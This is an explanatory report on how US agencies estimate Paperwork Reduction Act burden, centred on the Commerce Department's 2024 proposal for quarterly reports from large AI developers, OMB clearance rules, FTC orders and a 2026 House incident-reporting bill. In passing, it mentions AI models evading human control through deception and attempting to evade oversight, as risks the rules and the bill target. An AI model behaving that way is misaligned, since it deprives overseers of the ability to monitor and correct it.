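# Paperwork Reduction Act burden estimates for federal AI developer reporting rules

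## What the Paperwork Reduction Act requires and what a burden estimate is

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) governs how US federal agencies collect information from the public. Congress passed it in 1980 and rewrote it in 1995. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must first estimate how much time and money answering will take, publish that estimate for comment, and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Tax returns, benefit applications and industry compliance reports all go through this process, and a rule requiring developers of large AI models to report on their work would too. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such a rule in September 2024, it estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, and trade associations replied that the figure was too low.

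Agencies have reason to estimate burden before asking a question because writing it takes them little effort, while the work of answering falls on others. The law's purposes, as listed in the U.S. Code, begin with minimizing the public's paperwork burden and include getting the greatest possible public benefit from the information the government holds. Those aims conflict when useful information is burdensome to produce, and officials need some idea of the burden to weigh one aim against the other. People disagree about whether the process gives them that. In *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, Mechanick (2025) traces the law back through a century of attempts to limit needless paperwork and argues that it now undermines its own purposes.

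### What counts as a collection, and what counts as burden

The Act's scope depends on how OMB defines "collection of information" and "person" in *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. A collection of information is a federal request or requirement that ten or more persons, including corporations, report, keep records or disclose facts in answer to identical questions. It can take any form, such as a web form, a telephone survey, a contract term or a duty to keep logs, whether or not a response is mandatory. A rule that makes companies post information on their own websites is also a collection, even if the agency never receives a copy.

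Burden is the time, effort and money that people spend to produce, keep or hand over the information. OMB's regulation lists nine activities that count:

- reading the instructions
- developing, buying, installing and running technology to collect and verify the information
- doing the same for technology to process and maintain it
- doing the same for technology to disclose it
- changing the methods a respondent used to meet earlier requirements
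- training staff to respond
- searching data sources
- completing the answer and reviewing it
- sending it

The statute's own list is shorter, with six items as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024). It has a single entry for technology and doesn't mention training. Both lists cover much more than the time spent filling in a form. At a large company, burden includes the time an engineer spends pulling records and the time a lawyer spends checking the draft. It excludes work the company would do anyway, if the agency can show that the work is usual and customary.

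### From draft to control number

An office within the agency first reviews the program staff's request to collect information, and it must be independent enough of those staff to judge the request fairly. Under *44 USC 3506*, its review must include a "specific, objectively supported estimate of burden," an evaluation of why the agency needs the information, and a plan for collecting it.

Next the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It must invite comment on the accuracy of the burden estimate, including its method and assumptions. A company that thinks the estimated hours are wrong can therefore say so before the agency sends the request to OMB.

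After receiving the comments, the agency submits its request to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. The main document is the supporting statement, in which the agency answers 18 standard questions about the collection. A senior official certifies, among other things, that the agency needs the information and is not needlessly duplicating something it could get elsewhere. On or before the day of submission, the agency also sends the Federal Register another notice, which lists the likely respondents, the frequency of response and the total annual burden. The public then has 30 days to send comments to OIRA.

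OIRA then has 60 days to approve the collection, order changes or refuse. It considers whether the collection is the least burdensome way to meet the agency's need, whether it duplicates information the agency can already get, and whether it has "practical utility," meaning that the agency will use what it receives. Under the regulation, OIRA will not approve a requirement to report more often than quarterly or to answer in writing in under 30 days, unless the agency can show a statutory requirement or other substantial need. An agency that demands trade secrets must normally prove that it has procedures to protect them. If OIRA does not decide within the 60 days, the agency can claim approval by default, for one year at most.

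OMB approves a collection by assigning it a control number, which the agency must display on the form or publish with the rule. Approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency must repeat the internal review and public comment, apply at least 60 days before the number expires, and explain how it has used the information so far. It must also evaluate the burden the collection has actually imposed, so the agency is supposed to check its first estimate against experience within three years. OMB can reopen an approval sooner if the original estimate proves "materially in error."

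OMB can review a request faster in an emergency. OMB's regulation limits a control number granted this way to 90 days, although Congress raised the limit in the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents*, to 180 days in 1996.

### When the questions sit in a proposed rule

Most new reporting duties for companies are part of a regulation, which follows a different sequence. The notice of proposed rulemaking also serves as the 60-day notice if it asks for the same comments on burden. The agency must send the collection to OIRA by the day the proposal is published. OIRA then has 60 days to file comments, which go into the rulemaking's public record. When the agency publishes the final rule, it must explain how it responded to comments from OIRA and the public, or why it rejected them. It must submit the final version of the collection to OIRA by the same day, and OIRA has another 60 days to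 decide.

OIRA has less power to refuse a collection on this track. Under the statute, if OIRA received the proposal on time and did not comment within 60 days, it cannot later disapprove a collection that the rule specifically contains. It can still disapprove a collection if the agency failed to submit it properly, changed it substantially without giving OIRA 60 days' notice, or responded unreasonably to OIRA's comments. Courts cannot review OIRA's decision to approve such a collection or not to act on it. A company that objects to an estimate therefore probably has its best chance to challenge it during the comment period on the proposed rule.

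An agency that issues an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal, uses the ordinary path instead of this track. Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission also go through OIRA, but their members can override a refusal by majority vote.

### What happens without a control number

The Act has an unusual enforcement mechanism, a legal defense for the people asked for information. Under its public protection section, nobody can be penalized for failing to answer a collection if it lacks a valid control number, or if the agency never told them that they need not answer without one. Penalties include fines, damages, and the loss of a license or benefit. The protection is a complete defense that a respondent can raise at any point in the agency's proceedings or in court. The rule containing the questions stays on the books, but under OMB's regulation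 the part that demands information has no legal force until the agency corrects the approval.

OMB reads the protection as covering demands that agencies create but not duties that Congress imposes by statute, which is a large exception. For example, a person who fails to file a tax return cannot escape the penalty by pointing to a missing number on the form, because the duty to file comes from the tax code. Similarly, a lapse in approval would suspend the penalties for an AI reporting duty that rested only on an agency's regulation, but not for one written into an act of Congress.

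A wrong burden estimate does not give a respondent a defense for failing to answer. The defense depends on the control number and its accompanying notice, so a respondent still has to answer even if the work takes 500 hours and the approved estimate was 50.

### The arithmetic

The basic formula has three factors:

burden hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

Suppose an agency wants a safety report twice a year from each of 40 shipyards. It estimates that each report will take 15 hours: one to read the instructions, eight to search the yard's records, five to write and check the answer, and one to send it. The estimated burden is 40 shipyards × 2 reports × 15 hours = 1,200 hours a year.

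The agency reports those hours and their dollar value under Question 12 of the supporting statement. *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which OIRA maintains for federal staff, instructs agencies to use a "fully-loaded" wage, which adds benefits and other labor costs to hourly pay. At $80 an hour, the shipyards' time comes to $96,000. Question 13 covers costs other than the respondents' own labor, such as equipment, software and outside services, and separates one-time purchases from annual expenses. If each yard pays $500 a year to store the records, the agency enters $20,000. The guide tells agencies to report both kinds of burden per respondent and in total, which here means 30 hours and $500 for each yard, and 1,200 hours and $20,000 for all of them.

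The guide treats the fees of outside lawyers and consultants as a lump-sum cost, so a report that a law firm writes adds to the dollar estimate but not to the hours. The hours would increase if the company's own counsel wrote the same report.

Real estimates can be much larger than the shipyards'. In a 2018 table reproduced on the website omb.report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 153 respondents would file reactor license amendments six times a year, at 313 hours each. That makes 287,334 hours, or about $75.6 million at the commission's rate of $263 an hour. The commission estimated 2,000 hours for a single response of another kind, but this added nothing to the total because it expected nobody to file one. Estimates can also be very small. A Labor Department notice on securities lending by employee benefit plans, in the Federal Register (2025), lists 208 respondents making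 8,320 responses in 450 hours, or a little over three minutes each, with $93,683 of other costs listed separately.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the total proportionally. If an agency counts half the true number of respondents, its estimate will be half the true burden. The total also doesn't show how the work is spread. The shipyards' 1,200 hours could equally be one hour at each of 1,200 firms or 600 hours at each of two. OIRA's guide therefore calls for a frequency distribution when burden varies widely with the size or complexity of the respondent. For rules aimed at a handful of very large companies, the hours per respondent are much more informative than the total.

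OMB reports the government-wide paperwork burden to Congress every year, and its accounting for fiscal 2023 is an appendix to *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024). That year's total was 10.5 billion hours, up from 10.34 billion the year before, according to *From cuts to costs*, a critique by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. At 2,000 hours to a working year, this is the full-time labor of more than five million people. The American Action Forum, another think tank critical of regulatory costs, later reported more than 12.1 billion hours, but that is a running count, not a fiscal-year total. Most of the hours belong to the Treasury Department, mainly because of taxes. Almost any rule for AI developers would be a tiny share of these totals, so the government-wide figure is a poor guide to whether a particular rule is burdensome for the companies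 under it.

OMB's long-standing position, which the guide repeats, is that measuring burden is "often difficult and imprecise in the absolute" but that changes can be measured reliably. Unlike a tax form with decades of history, a new reporting rule has no earlier figure from which to measure a change.

### What the figure leaves out

A burden estimate covers the time and money spent producing and delivering information. It leaves out most of a rule's other effects, and benefits are the clearest example. The agency describes them in words when it explains why it needs the information, and OIRA considers them under practical utility, but no one subtracts them from the hours, so the estimate is the same however useful the information turns out to be.

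Burden estimates also mostly exclude the cost of substantive duties. If a rule required an AI developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, fix any problems, and report the results, writing the report would count as burden but fixing the model would not, however many months it took. The testing is harder to classify. The statute counts resources that people spend to "generate" information for an agency, which arguably includes a test that a company runs only because the agency wants the result. If the company would have run the test anyway, the customary-work exclusion weighs against counting it. Two careful analysts could produce very different totals for the same rule depending on whether they count the testing.

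Burden estimates also leave out losses from delay. If a company holds back a product while its lawyers finish a filing, the estimate includes the lawyers' hours but not the lost sales. Similarly, the Internal Revenue Service's burden figure for income tax excludes the tax itself, economic losses from poor choices about deductions and credits, and psychological costs (Federal Register, 2024). For public benefit programs, however, OMB told agencies in a 2022 memorandum to consider the stress of applying and the time people spend learning whether they qualify, and warned that the resulting estimates might be more complete and also higher.

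## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report, and its figure of 5,000 hours

In September 2024 BIS proposed that US companies report to it every quarter on very large AI training runs and computing clusters. The proposal takes up about five pages of the Federal Register (2024) and gives its burden estimate in one sentence. The estimate's credibility depends on what companies would have had to do. The proposal sets precise deadlines but specifies almost nothing about the questions companies would have had to answer.

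### Where the duty came from

The proposal originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training). The model must also be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it is. The proposal's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

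The order directed Commerce to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Section 705 lets the president obtain reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including to study whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS exercises this power by delegation. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly use AI models, so the government needed to know which companies were developing the most capable models, how reliable and secure those models were, and what dangerous abilities their developers had found.

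BIS had previously used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that these surveys usually led to a long assessment of one industry, and that BIS assessed the AI industry this way in 1994. The new duty would continue indefinitely, and the questions could change with the technology. Bullock thought this was lawful, but it makes the burden harder to estimate because most of BIS's experience is with questionnaires that a company answers once.

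BIS began with a one-off survey here too. The survey was mandatory, and BIS sent it on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the new reporting three days later. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), which announced the proposed rule, called the earlier exercise a pilot survey. Few agencies have a pilot to help them find out how long an answer takes before they estimate the burden of a new rule. But BIS did not mention in the proposal how many companies had answered, how many hours they had spent, or whether it had asked them about their hours.

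### What would have triggered a report

The proposal used the term "applicable activities" for the two things that would oblige a company to report:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, and which could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training

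A training run is any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The cluster's theoretical speed excludes the gain that some chips get from skipping zeros.

A cluster exactly at the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. A company could therefore own a cluster large enough to report without ever using it for a training run large enough to report.

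The duty would apply to any "covered U.S. person," which includes citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law together with their foreign branches. Universities and nonprofit research centers could qualify, but in practice only organizations with enormous computing power would reach the thresholds. BIS expected to revise the thresholds as the technology advanced, so the set of respondents could grow or shrink even if the questions stayed the same.

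BIS said it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, but the draft regulation is slightly broader, covering "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A company would apparently have to send a notice even for a very large model that was harmless. The executive order sets a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey. The 5,000 hours appear to exclude the work of answering that survey, because BIS gave the figure for "the specific survey required by this proposed rule."

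### The notices, the questions and the deadlines

Companies would report in two stages. Each quarter, a company with applicable activities would email BIS a notice identifying those activities. BIS would then send the company questions.

| What happens | What the company must send | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company has applicable activities, or plans some within six months | An email notice that identifies them | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
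| BIS sends questions | Answers to all of them | Within 30 calendar days |
| BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete | A revised version, repeatedly if necessary | Within 14 calendar days each time |
| BIS asks for clarification | Further answers | Within 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| The company no longer has applicable activities | An email affirming this | On each quarterly date, for seven quarters |

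The email is the easy part. Bullock, who supported the proposal, introduced it as a rule that would demand little of AI companies beyond "an e-mail or two" every few months. Bullock also observed, however, that it would give BIS very broad power to gather information. Most of the work would come from the questions, and BIS did not publish any. It would send them after receiving a notice, along with instructions on the form of the answers. The draft regulation required them to address four topics:

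- current and planned work on training or producing dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights (the trained model's parameters), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives
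- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concern national security

The last topic could cover almost anything, and the questions "may not be limited to" these four. Under this wording, BIS could have asked for copies of test reports that a company already had, which might take a few days, or for a written account of every security control at every data center, which might take a few months. Companies could not tell from the draft regulation which request to expect.

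The deadlines could also keep a company busy for most of a quarter. Suppose it gives notice on April 15 of a training run that it plans to start in August. If BIS sends questions on April 25, the answers are due on May 25. If BIS finds an answer incomplete on June 3, the company must resubmit it by June 17. If BIS then asks for clarification on June 24, the reply is due on July 1, two weeks before the next notice. The company would have to include the August run in that notice too, because each notice covers the next six months and notices are due every three months. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

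The quarterly notices and the 30-day deadline for the main answers are exactly at the limits in OMB's regulation. The 14-day and seven-day deadlines fall below the 30-day minimum. BIS could perhaps have argued that the minimum doesn't apply to them because they are for fixing an earlier answer, but it did not discuss the point.

A single large training run would also create a series of small reporting duties. After a quarter in which it gave notice, a company with nothing more to report would have to send an affirmation in each of the next seven quarters. The notice and affirmations would require at least eight emails, the last 21 months after the first. Any new applicable activity would restart the seven-quarter count.

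BIS's explanation of the rule and the draft regulation differ on what a company must do if its activities continue unchanged. Under the explanation, the company could make "a simple notification to that effect." The draft regulation doesn't include this option, and a company that gives notice of applicable activities "will receive questions from BIS" and must answer them all. A developer that runs large-scale training continuously would therefore submit either one full set of answers followed by brief updates, or as many as four full sets a year. The annual burden could be several times higher under the draft regulation, and BIS did not specify which version it used for its estimate.

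### What BIS wrote about the burden

BIS estimated that the survey would take "5,000 hours per year aggregated across all new respondents." It did not divide those hours among tasks such as reading the questions, gathering records, drafting and legal review. It also did not state any of the three factors in the basic formula, which are the number of companies, the responses per company and the hours per response. The proposal contains no dollar figure for the companies' time or for outside costs such as law firm fees.

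BIS counts companies only in a separate part of the proposal that it wrote to satisfy the Regulatory Flexibility Act, a law about the effect of rules on small businesses. There it assessed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." Dividing the 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies gives about 333 hours each, but BIS did not do this calculation. The low end of the range is inconsistent with the estimate, because zero companies would spend no hours. BIS must have assumed that at least one company would report, perhaps because it expected more companies to cross the thresholds soon.

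Another difficulty is that "new respondents" could mean either every company that would report under the rule, since all of them would be new to a quarterly duty, or only those that had not answered the January survey. BIS wrote elsewhere in the proposal that companies that had completed the survey would also have to file quarterly. They would not need to repeat what they had already reported, only to send any additions, updates or changes.

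On the narrower reading, the 5,000 hours cover newcomers but leave out all of that updating. The omission could be large, because BIS had chosen the survey's recipients for developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models. These companies are the most likely to be training new models and so to have changes to report every quarter.

The broader reading is probably right. In its next sentence, BIS referred to "this increase in respondent burden" and compared it with an approval it already held for other surveys, so "new" most naturally means new to that approval. But readers shouldn't have to infer this. BIS could have removed the doubt with a table that had separate rows for companies that had answered the survey and those that had not.

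BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal for 30 days, until October 11, 2024. It listed three subjects of particular interest: the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of sensitive data, and the thresholds. It did not specifically ask about the accuracy of the 5,000-hour figure, but it did say that a regular schedule would help companies plan and ease their burden.

### The approval BIS planned to use

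The estimate is brief partly because BIS planned to cover the AI reports under a generic clearance instead of seeking a separate approval for them. A generic clearance is a single OMB approval for a series of similar surveys. The agency explains its general plan once and takes public comments on it. It then submits each survey to OMB for a shorter review, with no further public comment.

The clearance, OMB control number 0694-0119, covers the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) studies of defense-related industries. In the 2022 supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS estimated that 28,000 companies a year would each spend 8 to 14 hours on a survey, with an average of 11 hours and a total of 308,000. It used a federal employee's salary to calculate the dollar value of that time.

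Surveys under this clearance had covered rocket propulsion, bare printed circuit boards, underwater acoustic transducers and the supply chain of the C-17 transport aircraft, among other subjects. They typically ask about employment, finances, suppliers, production and research, and request three years of past data and an estimate for the next year. Companies answer in a spreadsheet with drop-down menus and checkboxes. BIS said it kept open-ended questions to a minimum because they usually take the most time and yield the least. It also tests each draft on experts and companies before submitting it to OMB.

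BIS wrote that the AI reports would not require any change to the burden or cost estimates for this "overall umbrella clearance." The proposal's 5,000 hours are 1.6% of the clearance's 308,000, or about as much time as 455 ordinary respondents would spend. Even if BIS had added the hours and 15 more companies to the totals, the average would have risen only from 11 hours to 11.2. A reader could not have told from the clearance's summary figures that a few respondents faced a far heavier burden than the rest.

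BIS's position is defensible as accounting. A generic clearance has a maximum number of burden hours per year, and the agency counts each survey's hours against it. If BIS expected its other surveys to use less than 303,000 hours in a typical year, the AI reports would fit under the existing maximum. But that would not show that 5,000 hours was a good estimate, or that quarterly AI reports belonged under the clearance at all.

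### Whether the reports fit a generic clearance

*Paperwork Reduction Act* (Sunstein, 2010), a memo to all agencies from the head of OIRA at OMB, describes the collections suited to a generic clearance as "usually voluntary, low-burden, and uncontroversial." The examples are mostly customer satisfaction surveys, focus groups, tests of draft questionnaires, and contests. Mandatory quarterly reports about the security of the most advanced AI models look very different from these.

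That comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because the word "usually" allows exceptions, and OMB had already made one by approving the clearance for BIS's industrial surveys, which are mandatory. The memo also lets an agency judge whether burden is low by total hours, number of respondents or hours per respondent. The AI reports would easily pass on the first two measures but do badly on hours per respondent, which matters most to the companies.

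The proposed reporting requirements were controversial. Bullock recounts that prominent Republicans had spent months arguing that the executive order misused the Defense Production Act. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation repeated the objection in a comment on the proposed rule. Bullock found the legal argument weak.

The memo's definition of a generic clearance is a better guide than its examples. It requires that the collections use "very similar methods," that OMB be able to judge their need and usefulness in advance, and that the agency be unable to work out the details of each one until later. The AI reports fit the last condition well, because BIS could not have known in advance what it would need to ask about future models. They also share a legal basis and a broad purpose with the industrial surveys, which gives OMB some grounds for judging their usefulness in advance.

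The methods are much less similar. An industrial survey is a standard questionnaire that a company answers once, whereas an AI developer would face repeated notices, questions that could vary from quarter to quarter, and follow-up requests with short deadlines. BIS's 2022 supporting statement described none of these features. The statement includes a standard question about special circumstances, where an agency would explain a deadline of under 30 days, and BIS answered that there were none. The public had no reason to think in 2022 that the clearance might later cover recurring AI reports, and BIS received no comments on it.

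On balance the reports fit the clearance poorly, mainly because they recur and have no fixed questions. The poor fit would not necessarily have stopped BIS. Under the memo, if a survey falls outside a generic clearance, OMB either returns it to the agency for more work or requires the full process, with public notice and comment. OMB could also have accepted BIS's view that AI reporting was another kind of industrial survey.

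A fuller estimate might have appeared at that stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a separate supporting statement for its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, a survey of the microelectronics industry, under the same control number, 0694-0119. The AI questions would probably have needed one too. But companies would have seen that estimate only after their chance to comment on the proposed rule had passed. Relying on this control number also carried a legal risk for BIS. If BIS had sent out questions that OMB had not reviewed, a company could have argued that the number did not cover them and that the company could not be penalized for refusing to answer.

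### After the order's revocation

The rule was close to completion when the administration changed. The fall 2024 Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules that federal agencies are working on, listed the AI reporting rule at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). Bullock had predicted in October that BIS would soon adopt some version of it unless the next administration changed course.

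President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This ended the order's instruction to Commerce to require the reports, but it did not repeal section 705, so BIS could in principle have continued on its own initiative. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the final rule stage, months after the revocation. Agencies often carry old entries forward, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the rule.

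BIS has apparently neither finalized the rule nor formally withdrawn it, but its status is unclear. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists pending, completed and withdrawn rules from a more recent Commerce agenda. The AI reporting rule is not among them, but the firm included only rules that affect international trade and might have left this one out for that reason. AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), although the entry uses a copy of the text from November 2024.

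The generic clearance continued without the AI rule. BIS began the renewal in June 2025 with a 60-day notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), which put the annual cost to the public at zero. A second *Agency Information Collection Activities* notice (2025) opened the final 30 days of comment on August 28. The totals were unchanged from 2022, at 28,000 respondents, 11 hours each and 308,000 hours overall. Neither notice mentions AI, and the second gives the frequency of the surveys as "on occasion" rather than quarterly. BIS had already decided that adding the AI reports would not change the totals, so the unchanged figures are little evidence of its plans for the rule.

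## When questions to a few AI companies need OMB approval

An agency needs OMB's approval only if it puts identical questions to ten or more persons. This threshold rarely matters in most industries, because answers from nine banks or nine farms would reveal little about the rest. But BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for advanced AI in 2024, so questionnaires to nine well-chosen companies might reach nearly everyone who trains the largest models. If only the number of questionnaires mattered, an agency could survey the industry without estimating the burden, taking comments or applying to OMB. OMB's rules for counting respondents partly prevent this.

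### How to count to ten

The count includes everyone to whom an agency addresses the questions within any 12-month period. An agency that sends a questionnaire to six developers in March and four more in November has reached ten, but it would not have if it had waited until the following April to contact the last four.

The count can also exceed the number of letters the agency sends. Under OMB's definition, which the Department of Energy reproduces in its directives, the count includes separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates if the first recipient would reasonably be expected to pass the questions to them. An agency that writes to four technology groups could reach 12 persons if each group has to consult a cloud subsidiary and a research subsidiary. The count excludes employees who answer as part of their jobs and contractors that a company hires to help it comply.

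The exact number of companies matters less when the requirement is in a "rule of general applicability", which binds anyone who meets its terms rather than a list of named companies. OMB treats any reporting, recordkeeping or disclosure requirement in such a rule as involving ten or more persons, so the agency cannot avoid the need for OMB approval by showing that only three companies meet the terms.

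The other rule covers questions addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry." OMB presumes that these involve ten or more persons, even if they are not part of a regulation. Evidence can normally rebut a presumption, so this rule is hard to apply to a very small industry. An agency might question all seven companies in an industry and be able to prove that there are only seven. If that proof rebuts the presumption, the presumption matters only when the number of companies is uncertain. If it does not, the presumption works much like the rule on general regulations. OMB's text supports the first reading slightly better, because it uses "deemed" for regulations and "presumed" for industries.

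The regulation also doesn't define "industry" or "substantial majority." Four companies might do most of the world's large-scale AI training while dozens of others develop smaller models. Questions to those four would reach a substantial majority of the industry by computing power but a small minority by number of companies.

The Act applies to identical questions, even if answering them is voluntary. An agency that negotiates a different set of questions with each developer could therefore argue that it isn't running a single collection, though that argument would not be convincing if it had only changed a few words in each letter. OMB's regulation also excludes facts that officials learn by direct observation, which matters when the government tests a model itself instead of asking the developer about it.

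### The exemptions

Some inquiries fall outside the Act however many people they reach. The U.S. Code exempts information that the government collects during:

- a federal criminal investigation or prosecution
- a civil lawsuit to which the United States is a party
- an administrative action or investigation against specific individuals or entities
- certain compulsory demands under antitrust and trade law
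- intelligence activities

The exemption for specific investigations is probably the most useful to an agency that regulates AI companies. If the agency suspects one developer of deceiving customers, it can demand documents without consulting OMB, and it can do the same with a dozen developers if it suspects each one individually. But the Act does cover general investigations of a category of companies, such as an entire industry. An inquiry into how AI developers in general protect their models would therefore need approval if it reached ten of them. In antitrust investigations, however, the compulsory demands on the list stay exempt even if the investigation is industry-wide.

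The intelligence exemption relies on an executive order's definition of intelligence activities, which covers only those the order authorizes intelligence agencies to conduct. The National Security Agency (NSA) could use the exemption for some of its AI work. The Commerce Department would have much more difficulty using it, even for questions about national security, because the Act has no general national security exemption. BIS based its AI proposal on national defense needs and still planned to use an OMB control number.

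### The BIS rule and the FTC's orders

The BIS proposal clearly needed OMB approval under OMB's rule on general regulations, because it was a draft regulation for any US person above its thresholds. The range of zero to 15 companies affects the size of the burden but not the need for approval.

BIS might have had a better argument that the Act did not apply if it had written no regulation. It could have used its subpoena power under the Defense Production Act to send demands to nine named developers every quarter. Those nine would probably have included most companies above the thresholds, so the industry presumption would have been the main obstacle. The Act has the somewhat perverse effect that an agency can face more paperwork for publishing a general rule than for sending private demands to almost the same companies.

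The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has used the second method. Section 6(b) of its governing statute lets it order companies to file special reports for a study, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. It has sent two sets of these orders to AI companies:

| Date | Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
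| September 2025 | Chatbots that act as companions, and their effects on children | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI |

The orders are compulsory, but the two sets went to five and seven recipients, both below the threshold of ten. The sets aren't counted together because they asked different questions and were 20 months apart. Corporate structure also affects the count, since Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order in 2025. If the recipients had needed to pass the questions to three other subsidiaries, the 2025 total would have reached ten.

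The FTC's announcements of these inquiries did not give the PRA as a reason for the number of recipients, but the agency's past studies suggest that it pays attention to the limit. It sent orders to nine data brokers in 2012, nine social media and video companies in 2020, and nine retailers, wholesalers and suppliers in 2021, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. When it wanted to study about 40 companies that assert patents, it went through the full PRA process, which took from the fall of 2013 until August 2014. But the AI inquiries went to only five and seven companies, so the PRA may have had no influence on them. The FTC might simply have wanted information from those particular companies.

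The industry presumption is a more serious problem for the 2024 orders than for the 2025 orders. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft dominate the US cloud market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-known independent developers. A company could have argued that the FTC had questioned a substantial majority of the industry. The FTC could have replied that many other companies sell cloud services or develop AI, and that it was studying a few particular partnerships. The FTC's argument seems stronger, at least if the majority is measured by number of companies rather than market share. The FTC could not have safely relied on the exemption for investigations of specific entities, because it can conduct a 6(b) study without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

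### A possible FCC standard

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. It directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The order did not itself require companies to report anything, and the FCC could decide against a standard, so no burden estimate was due at that stage. If the FCC proposed a binding standard, it would almost certainly do so in a general regulation, and would then have to estimate the burden even if only a handful of developers were large enough to be covered. As an independent commission, the FCC could override a refusal by OIRA, but it would still need a control number.

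If the federal standard lacked a valid OMB control number, companies might argue both that it had displaced their reporting duties under state law and that the PRA prevented anyone from penalizing them for ignoring it. A court might not accept both arguments, but the possibility gives states a reason to care about a procedural step that normally concerns only the agency and the companies.

### Two bills in the House

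A reporting duty created by Congress would change the analysis, because the PRA binds agencies and not Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of learning of specified events or capabilities. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of model weights, and abilities that could greatly help someone conduct cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Developers would also have to report some events they avoided only by luck.

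The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced as H.R. 9477 on June 25, 2026, and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would require Commerce to minimize "undue reporting burden" but does not mention the PRA or estimate the burden. It needs to do neither, since Congress can pass a law without OMB's permission. Congress sometimes exempts a new program from the PRA, but this bill does not, so Commerce would have to estimate the burden when it wrote the regulations. Those regulations would set the thresholds that decide which developers must report, so OMB would treat them as reaching ten persons even if only six developers met the thresholds.

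Commerce would also be short of time. The bill allows 180 days to issue the regulations that designate developers. The public comment period on burden takes 60 days, and OIRA may take another 60 to review the final version, which leaves 60 days for everything else if the steps run one after another. Commerce could save some time by finishing the regulations before OIRA completed its review, but it could not enforce its reporting requirements until it had an OMB control number.

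If Commerce never obtained OMB approval, the penalty protection would not cover the seven-day duty, on OMB's reading, because that duty would be in the statute. But the bill would also let Commerce add new kinds of reportable events and require "such other information" as it thought appropriate. A developer could more plausibly refuse those additions, because Commerce would have created them. It might also argue that the whole duty depended on Commerce's regulations, since no developer would have to report until Commerce designated it. That argument is weaker, because the requirement to report would still come from Congress.

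The distinction could greatly affect how much a developer owes. The maximum penalty is $2 million per offense, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offense, so a developer that did not respond for 30 days could owe up to $60 million.

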